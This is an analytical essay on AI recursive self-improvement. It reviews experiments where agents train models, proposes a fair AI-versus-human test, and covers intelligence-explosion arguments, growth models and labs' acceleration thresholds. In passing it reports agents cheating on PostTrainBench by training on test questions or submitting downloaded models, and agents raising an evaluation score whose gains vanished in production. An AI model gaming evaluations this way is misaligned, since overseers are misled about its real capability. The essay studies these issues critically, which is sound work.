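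Several groups have used teams of agents. *AutoScientists* (2026) divided the work on a small GPT into architecture, training schedule and optimizer, and ran each experiment for five minutes. It lists seven improvements, including a different way to initialize weight matrices and a different final learning rate. The list slightly overcounts, because one item is a new measurement of the starting point and another concerns how the code is compiled. Agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) likewise improved public training recipes with known techniques, and no person intervened during the search.

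*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) reports the strongest result on a whole training procedure. Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight GPUs, had 104 hours to turn Qwen3-4B-Base into a model that does well on mathematics, logic, code, knowledge, instruction following and multi-step tasks. They received no research advice and could not use another model as a teacher, but they could read each other's notes and build on each other's models. The table shows the best average score at each stage among the models that led to the final one.

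| Stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuning on public examples of reasoning | 49.7 |
| RL | 61.7 |
| Combining the agents' models | 65.5 |
| Training on the model's own best answers | 66.1 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, for comparison | 66.4 |

During RL, one agent noticed that its model fell into repetitive loops when it always chose the most probable next token, as it had to on five of the six tests. RL hadn't fixed this because it trained the model on answers generated with some randomness, which rarely loop. The agent rewrote the training program so that the model produced a quarter of its practice answers without randomness, and rebuilt the set of training problems. Its next model improved from 49.7 to 57.3, and another agent adopted the change.

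The agents combined models by averaging their weights, then moved the average further from the base model:

θ_new = θ_base + f(θ_average − θ_base)

With f between 1.2 and 1.3, this exaggerates what the models have learned. It improved logic but reduced knowledge somewhat. In the last stage, the combined model wrote four answers to each problem and trained on the shortest correct one.

The researchers also had a second set of tests, which the agents didn't know about. When they remeasured the models after the campaign with longer answers allowed, the agents' model scored 67.3 on the original tests and 48.2 on the hidden ones, while Qwen's version scored 66.5 and 47.9. The differences between the two models are well within the margin of error, but the hidden tests show that the agents hadn't just fitted their model to the scores they could see, a possibility the thesis's experiment didn't rule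 out. The agents also re-evaluated 23 of their best models. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, but the average drop across all 23 was only 0.4 points.

Although the averages were equal, the agents' model was much better at multi-step tasks and clearly worse at logic and mathematics. Qwen's separate reasoning model was far ahead of both, with 80.5 and 63.0.

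Every stage used a known method, and the agents had starter code for fine-tuning, RL and combining models. They chose the order and the data, and wrote the change to RL and the programs for the last stage. The ban on teachers did not keep out data distilled from stronger models, and within an hour all four agents had settled on the same public collection of such reasoning examples. They rarely checked whether its answers were right. Zhou and colleagues see the agents' lack of variety as the clearest limit, since four copies of one model tend to start with the same idea. Even so, the agents made every research decision during the campaign, so they came much closer to determining a whole learning algorithm than Sonnet did with its simplified GRPO.

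### When agents choose only the data

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower skill. Agents chose the training examples and a few settings for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the optimizer and the rest of the training code stayed fixed. Claude Opus 4.8 supplied any reasoning or worked solutions the agents asked for. Four agents each worked on six benchmarks, with up to 16 hours and $500 of training for each.

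The chosen model beat the untrained one in 20 of the 24 cases. The largest gain was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, where the score rose from 12% to 46%. But the researchers selected and scored the models on the same tasks, and much of the gain could have come from distilling Claude.

The evidence that agents learned from feedback is weaker. A later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 cases, or 58%. If four attempts differed only by luck, a later one would beat the first 75% of the time, and these agents made a median of 4.5 attempts. Meng and colleagues also point out that in 18 of the 23 cases where an agent continued after its best attempt, its last attempt was worse, which is unsurprising because no attempt after the best one could have been better. Single runs are more informative. On a set of competition math problems, Claude Sonnet 5 scored below 15% on eight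 attempts and then jumped to 55%, which is hard to attribute to luck.

### Whose algorithm it is

P3 requires a system to determine how it learns from *its* training signals. In the thesis's main experiment, Claude and GPT-5 designed the training of a small GPT-2 and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. This doesn't satisfy P3 whether the system is taken to be Claude, which didn't change its own learning algorithm, or the model being trained, which didn't help design its training.

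A1 allows a system to consist of several networks, so one could count Claude and the small model as one system. That system chooses how part of itself learns. But only the small model improves, and it can't do research, so a second round starts with the same researcher as the first. The same is true of Athanor, where Claude Opus 5.5 improved a model with 4 billion parameters. In the RL experiment, the ideator's weights did change, but by a method that people had chosen.

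For the gains to build on each other, the system would have to use its recipe to train its own successor. AlphaEvolve has come close to this in one respect, by speeding up the training of Gemini, the model that proposes its edits. It found a faster way to do some of the matrix multiplications, which shortened the training by about 1%. But the change affected only speed, so by Yang's formula it counts no more than a faster chip does.

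In a separate experiment, Meng and colleagues tried a more direct version by having an agent running on Kimi K2.6 choose training data to improve Kimi K2.6. Before this training, the model solved 33% of 100 difficult software tasks. The agent's first model to finish training solved 8%, because a conversion error had removed the results of tool calls from the training examples. The agent found and fixed the error, tried other data and settings, and reached 21%, but none of its models matched the original.

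One of the agent's own checks makes this failure hard to interpret. To test whether training itself was doing the damage, the agent trained an adapter for one step on a single 39-token example, with a negligible learning rate. This should have left the model practically unchanged, but the model solved only 22% of the tasks. With 100 tasks, the drop could be due to chance. If it wasn't, running the model with an adapter must have somehow lowered its score, and the agent's better datasets may have done little harm. Meng and colleagues think the agent wasn't yet good enough at research to improve such a capable model.

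## Improving the system better than its creators can

Kimi K2.6 failed to improve itself in Meng and colleagues' experiment, but human engineers with the same budget might have failed too. Yang's one-sentence definition requires a comparison with human engineers. P1 to P3 leave out this comparison, so it needs a separate test.

### Why the comparison is a separate requirement

A system with all three properties can still improve more slowly than its engineers could improve it, and a system can outdo its engineers at one step without having any of these properties. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that rewrites the code of an AI research agent and keeps a new version if it scores higher on hidden data. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the agent's score from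 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. On four benchmarks not used to choose the rewrites, the final agent matched or beat the production agent. AIDE² has none of the three properties because, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it changed only the code around fixed language models.

The comparison of eight days with two years leaves out the large amount of human work that AIDE² started with. Its first agent was a simplified version of one that Weco's engineers had designed, and the human-designed production agent did the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues also tried giving the rewriting job to an agent that AIDE² had produced about halfway through. After 50 steps, three runs with this agent reached an average score of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the production agent, a result they call inconclusive. AIDE² clearly produced a good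 research agent, but they have not shown that this agent is better than the human-designed one at improving research agents.

### A fair test

A fair test would give the same starting model to three teams: AI alone, people alone, and people with AI. Each team would get the same computing power for experiments, the same time and the same total amount of money, and would work through several rounds of improvement. If S is the final model's score on a hidden test, the AI system meets Yang's standard at that budget when

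S(AI alone) > S(people alone) + m

The margin m has to be large enough to rule out luck, so the organizers would need to repeat the contest to estimate how much the scores vary.

All teams need the same starting model because a team that starts from another's results would get credit for work it didn't do. Computing power and money need separate limits because people cost far more per hour than AI agents. With only a limit on money, the AI team could run many more experiments than the people. With both limits, the AI team can use the money it saves on salaries for more thinking, but not for extra experiments.

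The test has to be hidden because every team will fit its model to any scores it can see. People may still choose the test, since Yang expects them to keep setting the goals. The contest needs several rounds because the improvement must be continual. The model the AI team produces in one round should do the research in the next. Otherwise, the contest measures how well a fixed researcher improves some other model.

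Yang's sentence doesn't say whether the creators may use AI. If they may, the AI system has to pass a harder test:

S(AI alone) > S(people with AI) + m

People working with an AI could always let it do everything, so they would do worse than the AI alone only if they made bad decisions or if their salaries used up money better spent on the AI. Even equal results would mean that people no longer contribute anything.

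### How the length of the contest can change the winner

Suppose that after t hours, AI alone has gained 10t/(t + 8) points and people alone have gained 0.02t.

| Time | AI alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 days | 9.4 | 2.4 |
| 30 days | 9.9 | 14.4 |

The AI finds the easy improvements quickly but never gets past 10 points. The people progress slowly but steadily, and overtake the AI after 492 hours, or about 20 days. The AI would therefore win an 8-hour contest but lose a 30-day one.

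People working with AI could do better than either alone. If their gains add up, the team should use the AI until another hour of its work adds less than 0.02 points, at about hour 55, and then have the people take over. By day 30, the team would have gained about 22 points.

The same thing can happen with money instead of time. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the agent. For the nanoGPT speedrun, METR very roughly estimates that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labor. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, agents in METR's earlier tests often solved simple, cheap tasks faster than people. The LessWrong post *An Apple-Picking Model for AI R&D* concludes that it can make sense to spend money on agents first and then on people,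 unless AI can do all of the research.

The post discusses *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham, 2026), in which each new generation of AI brings a one-time jump in progress rather than a lasting acceleration. In the example, the AI team would need a new 10-point jump about every three weeks to keep up with the people. A single-round contest couldn't show whether those jumps continue.

### Agents against official models

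*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a pretrained model, one H100 chip, internet access and 10 hours to make the model as good as possible on one benchmark. It used four small models and seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science, coding, function calling (using software tools correctly), writing and health advice. It compared the agents' results with those of the instruction-tuned versions that the models' developers released. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B.

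| | Four models, March 2026 | Qwen3-4B only, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Best general-purpose agent | 23.2 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 36.5 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Official version | 51.1 | 44.8 |

The best agent closed 36% of the gap to the official versions in March and 79% in November. Some of that difference could come from the choice of model, since the March figures cover all four models.

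Each side has an advantage in this comparison. The companies' official post-training can take thousands of GPU hours, but their models have to be good at many tasks, while each agent trained a separate model for each benchmark. Most of the agents' wins came from this specialization. One agent raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version, which also had to handle many other tasks. When Athanor's agents had to train one model for six kinds of task, they only matched Qwen's official version, even with far more computing power than 10 hours on one chip.

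Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model instead of training one. Rank and colleagues used a language model to detect these cases and gave them the untrained model's score. Without such a check, an AI team could win the contest by handing in its opponents' model.

### Models and experts with the same budget

RE-Bench, an early benchmark from 2024, compared agents with human experts at AI research engineering. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) object in *TasteVal* that such benchmarks mix the skill of deciding which experiments to run with the skill of coding them. In their benchmark, a human or model researcher only describes the experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs the code, and is not told whether the researcher is a person or a model.

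There are eight tasks, which include choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 and 120 hours of total time. The researcher sees scores on a validation set, but a separate hidden test decides the result. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, paid them to read up on their topics beforehand, and took the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. They then compared how much computing the two sides needed to reach the same score:

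compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed / GPU hours the model needed

If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.84, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison favored the experts, because it compared each model's typical performance over six runs with the best of at least two experts.

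An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's salary. Opus 5.5 could make 32 attempts for the price of one human attempt, but they would use up to 1,280 GPU hours instead of 40. Spending more on thinking brought a smaller and less certain benefit. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think much more between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and its cost rose by 53%. The confidence interval for that factor is 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped at all.

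The models' results may also have depended on having a clear score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and validation scores in four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. No expert tried the tasks this way, so people might have done just as badly. With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

The strongest experts were better at telling real improvements from luck. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. But the experts weren't more inventive by the study's standard. None of the models' 540 submissions contained a component that was new to the research literature, and none of the experts' did either.

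TasteVal comes closest to the fair test, with equal computing power, equal time limits and a hidden measure. Jaffe and Sherburn did not let the experts use AI to design experiments, but did let them use Claude to write code, so the experts were between people alone and people with AI. The models also had only one round, and they worked on separate small models, so Opus 5.5 was no better at research after the contest. 40 GPU hours may also be too few for people to catch up.

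### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic has run its own comparison on a problem called weak-to-strong training, where a strong model has to learn from a weaker one. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (strong model's score − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's full potential − weak teacher's score)

If the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with good training, a PGR of 0.23 corresponds to a score of about 65%, and a PGR of 0.97 to about 79%.

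Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two people spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier research and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then started from the human baseline and reached 0.97 after five more days. Their 800 total hours of research cost about $18,000. The technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, concludes that the agents outperform human researchers.

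The improvement is impressive, but the agents had more working hours than the two researchers. Two people working 12 hours a day for a week would put in 168 hours, about a fifth of the agents' total. The agents also started from where the researchers had stopped. A fairer comparison would have given the researchers another five days, and perhaps several colleagues.

The choice of measure mattered even more. The agents, which had access to an evaluation server while they worked, were much better than the people at raising the score. But according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production, so a developer who wanted a better production model would have gained little.

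### Whether the thesis meets its own standard

Yang makes two statements about the thesis's results that are hard to reconcile. The first, at the end of the chapter on automated research, is that the ultimate goal of continual, autonomous self-improvement "remains distant". The second, two pages later, is that the definition is "satisfied, but only through brute force", by which Yang means that AI makes up for worse data and weaker research by producing more of both.

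A system that gets a better result than people on the same budget is better at improving itself, even if it uses brute force, such as running a thousand mediocre experiments. But none of the thesis's experiments shows AI improving itself better than people could on equal terms. Ordinary retrieval gave better answers to questions about the QuALITY books than training on EntiGraph's text did. Doubling the model's size, which any engineer could have done, helped slightly more than SBP's synthetic text in the short training run. The search for learning algorithms narrowly beat the best student at one task, and its best result at the other took about nine times as long as the human record.

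The three experiments also used different models.

| Experiment | Model that did the work | Model that improved |
|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph (P1) | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 8B |
| SBP (P2) | A 3B or 6B model that Yang pretrained | A new model of the same size |
| Search for learning algorithms (P3) | Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet or GPT-5 | GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |

Definition 1 requires one system to have all three properties. Finding each property in a different model doesn't show that any one model has all three. A1 allows all of these models to be called one system, but that wouldn't connect them, since none of the experiments used a model that another had improved.

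Combining the methods would also create a new problem, because SBP trains a new model from scratch. The new model would lack anything the old one had learned through EntiGraph unless the system added the EntiGraph texts to the new training data. Yang's more modest description, that each chapter is a step toward the standard, fits the evidence better than the claim that the standard has been met.

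### The argument from Einstein's equations

Yang accepts that outworking people isn't the same as surpassing them, but uses an example from physics to argue that a creation can surpass its creator. Einstein published the field equations of general relativity in 1915. In 1917, he applied them to the whole universe and found that they didn't allow a universe that contained matter and stayed the same size. Astronomers at the time believed the universe was static, so he added a term, the cosmological constant, to make a static solution possible. In 1929, Edwin Hubble showed that distant galaxies are moving away from us, and that the more distant ones are moving faster. Yang concludes that the original equations contained a truth that Einstein had denied.

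The mathematics is short in the simplest case, a universe with flat space and evenly spread matter. Let a be the scale factor, which describes how distances between galaxies grow or shrink, and let ȧ be its rate of change. With G for Newton's gravitational constant and ρ for the density of matter, the equations give

(ȧ/a)² = 8πGρ/3

(The thesis also divides the right-hand side by c², which would be correct if ρ were an energy density instead of a mass density.) In a static universe of this kind, ȧ is zero, so ρ must also be zero and the universe must be empty. If a universe of this kind contains matter and is expanding, a grows in proportion to t^(2/3), so the expansion slows down but never stops.

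This is a real example of a theory with consequences that its author didn't accept. But people had to find those consequences and check them. Einstein found that the equations had no static solution, Alexander Friedmann worked out how a changing universe would behave, and Hubble compared the distances of galaxies with their speeds. The equation above allows a universe to shrink as well as grow, because squaring ȧ removes its sign, so only observation could settle which was happening. Since the late 1990s, astronomers have known from observation that the expansion is speeding up, so the standard account of the universe now includes the cosmological constant that Einstein had added, though with a different value.

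Unlike an equation, an AI system can derive consequences itself, which helps Yang's case. AlphaZero, for example, worked out strong chess moves that its makers couldn't have found. But when a system reaches a conclusion that its makers reject, somebody still needs an independent way to check it, such as Hubble's measurements provided for the expansion of the universe.

In the defense slides, Yang answers "Absolutely yes!" to the question of whether AI can become truly stronger than its creator. The thesis more cautiously calls the analogy with general relativity "suggestive, not rigorous". Even if we accept the analogy, it supports a weaker claim than the one-sentence definition makes. General relativity led to a correct conclusion that Einstein had resisted, but its equations never produced a better theory of gravity, which physicists still have to work out themselves.

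## How the definition relates to arguments about recursive self-improvement

Arguments about recursive self-improvement are much older than Yang's definition, and their conclusion is more dramatic. In these arguments, machines build better successors to themselves, and each improvement could lead to further ones until machines far surpass human ability.

### The argument in its original texts

The statistician I. J. Good published the classic version of the argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument leaves out how much better each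 machine would be and how long it would take to design. If each generation took a hundred times as much work to design as the last, the explosion might end after two or three generations.

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, after which the Darwin Gödel Machine is named. It has a goal, written as a utility function, and a part that searches for proofs. It can rewrite any of its own code, including the proof search, but only after proving that rewriting now will earn more utility than continuing to search for something better. Schmidhuber could therefore prove that every rewrite is the best choice available, given the machine's starting assumptions. But the theorem doesn't guarantee how quickly the machine will find proofs, so it could run for a century without changing any of its code.

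Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the question of speed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In his view, the key quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional thinking a system gains by putting its thinking into better algorithms or faster computers. He looked for evidence in chess programs, computer chips and human evolution, among other places. Humans evolved from apelike ancestors without enormously larger brains or enormously more natural selection, which he took as a sign that returns don't fall off steeply. But evolution is weak evidence about machine learning research, because producing a cleverer animal doesn't improve the process of natural selection.

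Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put the argument into a formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom defined optimization power as the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance as how hard the system is to improve. He also defined a crossover, the point after which most of the effort comes from the system itself instead of from people. After the crossover, every improvement adds to the optimization power, but recalcitrance may rise too.

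These texts share three premises:

1. The system can improve itself or build a better successor.
2. The improvement makes it better at producing the next one.
3. The returns don't shrink so fast that the process fades out.

### How the premises compare with P1 to P3

| | Yang's definition | The argument |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the improvement | The weights | Anywhere, including code and chips |
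| Source of the training signal | The system itself | Anyone |
| Old abilities | Must survive | Matter only if further improvement needs them |
| Effect on later improvement | None required | Must speed it up |
| Size of later gains | Any, as long as they continue | Must not shrink too fast |

The first premise is closest to P3, since a system that designs its own learning algorithm is improving itself in a way Good would have recognized. But the premise is much broader than P3. It would also cover a system that only rewrote its scaffold, or one that designed a faster chip for itself, although Yang excludes faster chips.

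P2 has no counterpart in the argument for recursive self-improvement. Suppose an AI system became an excellent research manager and hired ten thousand chemists and lawyers to write training problems for its successor. It would fail P2 because people supply the signal, but the successor could still be a better manager and hire more wisely. Retention, which P1 requires, also matters less to the argument. A system that forgot French and organic chemistry while getting better at machine learning would fail P1 but might improve itself faster than ever.

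The definition has no counterpart to the second premise. A model that studies every new medical paper and keeps what it learns meets P1, but knowing more about kidneys doesn't help it learn the next paper much faster. Even P3 allows a system that is no better at choosing its learning algorithm in its hundredth year than in its first. The Gödel machine, as thorough a self-improver as anyone has described, meets neither of Yang's assumptions, since it doesn't need weights or pretraining.

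### Growth with and without an explosion

The simplest growth model has one quantity, A, for the system's ability to improve AI:

dA/dt = A^r

A starts at 1. The exponent r combines Bostrom's two forces. A more able system puts more effort into the problem, but the remaining problems get harder. The table gives the time each doubling takes, in arbitrary units.

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
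|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

With r below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. At r = 1, growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time. With r above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and at r = 2 infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. No real system can do that, so the model must break down before then, when chips, energy or something else runs short.

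The second premise holds whenever r is above 0. At r = 0.5, a system that has become four times as able makes progress twice as fast, so its improvements do help it improve. But its doubling time still gets longer, because keeping it constant would require progress four times as fast. One can therefore consistently believe in recursive self-improvement and reject the explosion.

Yang's word "continual" doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a system satisfies P1 to P3 and improves by 10% in its first year, 5% in its second, 2.5% in its third, and so on. It improves every year forever, but

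1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × …

never gets past about 1.21. After four years it has reached 1.20, so nearly all the improvement it will ever make is behind it. If the gains shrink more slowly, as 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the year), there is no upper limit. But the first doubling takes about 620 years and the second takes more than 600,000. Both systems meet the definition as far as growth is concerned, and neither is what Good had in mind.

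### Estimates of the returns to research

Published estimates usually concern software, because AI systems could improve their own algorithms much sooner than they could build chip factories. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a given set of chips can do. The estimates measure how many times it doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. This number is often called r too, but it is different from the exponent above, so it is written s here.

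Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, and thinking is the only thing research needs. Doubling efficiency then doubles the research workforce, and apart from a constant factor, efficiency follows the growth model with

r = 2 − 1/s

The two numbers are equal only at 1, which is the dividing line for both. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for s, with a central value of 1.2.

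| s | r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.5 | 2.8 times | About 18,000 times |
| 1 | 1 | The same | 10 times |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.89 times | 6.3 times |
| 3.6 | 1.72 | 0.61 times | 2.5 times |

The outcomes range from a process that practically stops to one that ends almost as soon as it begins. Davidson and Houlden also assume that returns fall as software nears its physical limits, which the table leaves out. They estimate about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

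Researchers estimate s by comparing past growth in research effort with past growth in efficiency. But the number of researchers and the number of chips available for their experiments grew together. If the additional chips caused much of the efficiency growth, crediting that growth to the researchers makes the estimate too high for a future in which research labor grows but the number of chips doesn't.

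### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

People who expect a compute bottleneck argue that AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments. An idea that helps a small model can fail in a large one, so the most important ideas need tests near the largest scale, and these tests need more compute as models grow. A million brilliant researchers sharing one cluster would therefore not finish much sooner than a thousand.

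The opposing argument is that better researchers get more out of each experiment. They pick better ideas, find bugs before launching a run, and stop hopeless runs early. More efficient software also reduces the computing needed to train a model of any given ability, so the same chips can run more tests. Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison supports this argument, since Claude Opus 5.5 reached experts' scores with less than half the computing. But those tasks used at most 40 GPU hours, and the results didn't have to hold at the largest scale.

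Economists describe the dispute with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If L is research labor and C is computing for experiments, both set to 1 today and equally important, then

speed = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 this becomes √(LC), known as the Cobb-Douglas form. With C fixed at 1, the speed of research compared with today is:

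| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in 2025 from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got opposite results from the same data, depending on what counted as an experiment. Their basic model gave about 2.6, meaning labor could easily replace computing. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, the estimate fell to around zero, meaning labor could hardly replace computing.

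By November 2026, METR had found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns inside Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This counts against a strict limit in the near future, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, so outsiders can't use it to estimate σ or s.

### What the laboratories' safety policies count

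AI companies have had to turn these arguments into thresholds that they can check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several parts:

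- Anthropic must "observe or expect" that overall AI capabilities are improving at twice the normal rate.
- The normal rate is whichever is faster, the one Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research or the fastest it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
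- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings 3 times as much computing and a 3-fold improvement in algorithms, or 9-fold progress overall. A year at double the rate therefore brings 9 × 9, or 81-fold progress. If computing still grows only 3-fold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Doubling overall progress through research alone therefore requires research to produce results three times as fast.

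Anthropic had to clarify in an earlier revision that "doubling the rate of progress" does not mean doubling researchers' productivity, because readers could confuse the two. Acceleration also matters because it can come long before full automation. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that possibility.

Other companies have used similar tests. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its critical threshold at fully automated AI research. The evidence for this would be either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one threshold for AI progress substantially faster than in the past and another for AI that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at comparable cost.

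None of these tests requires new knowledge to enter the weights of an existing model, or the system to write its own training data. They measure research output, regardless of who directs the research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses "recursive self-improvement" just as broadly, for "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). This broad approach is sensible for a safety policy because if dangerous abilities arrive in half the time, a company has half the time to prepare, whether or not the system that produced them meets any definition of self-improvement.

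### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the outside evidence on Anthropic's threshold. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

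The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the estimates and how they vary.

| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
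| Other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR offers two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Only the first explanation would weaken the finding.

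The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, could explain the data from the released models alone, with the same rate of progress before and after. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation. Progress on messier work may also have sped up less, because well-specified tasks are the ones that a program or model can grade.

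An acceleration in AI progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability had already sped up around the release of reasoning models in 2024, apparently because of a new training method. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the latest acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% figure is the least certain number in the assessment, and readers can't examine the reasons for it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

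The finding surprised people who had thought carefully about the question. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic's securities filings and shows that the company changed its position within weeks. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened once. In a filing from that period, it also said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models".

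The day before, Anthropic had written in the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card that it didn't think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on an expectation. The company has not published which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

It is less clear whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold earlier. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of July 15 had crossed the threshold, but agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the risk report. Even so, Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic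 leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

Even doubling the past rate of progress may not be enough. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, other factors alone would have raised the rate to 1.2 times the old one. The policy also compares the actual rate with the one expected without AI, so on this reading Anthropic would have had to reach 2.4 times the old rate. METR's figures are too rough to show whether it did.

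### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks the threshold has already been crossed and that the doubling hides a much larger change. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the calculation has three steps:

1. Algorithms account for only part of overall progress, so they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the whole. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
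2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. In the Cobb-Douglas form with fixed computing, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor. Cotra settles on about 10 times.

Ten times the labor here means that every researcher does everything ten times as fast, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. The agreement between the two figures offers only limited reassurance, because METR had warned in its May review that well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind are hard to get.

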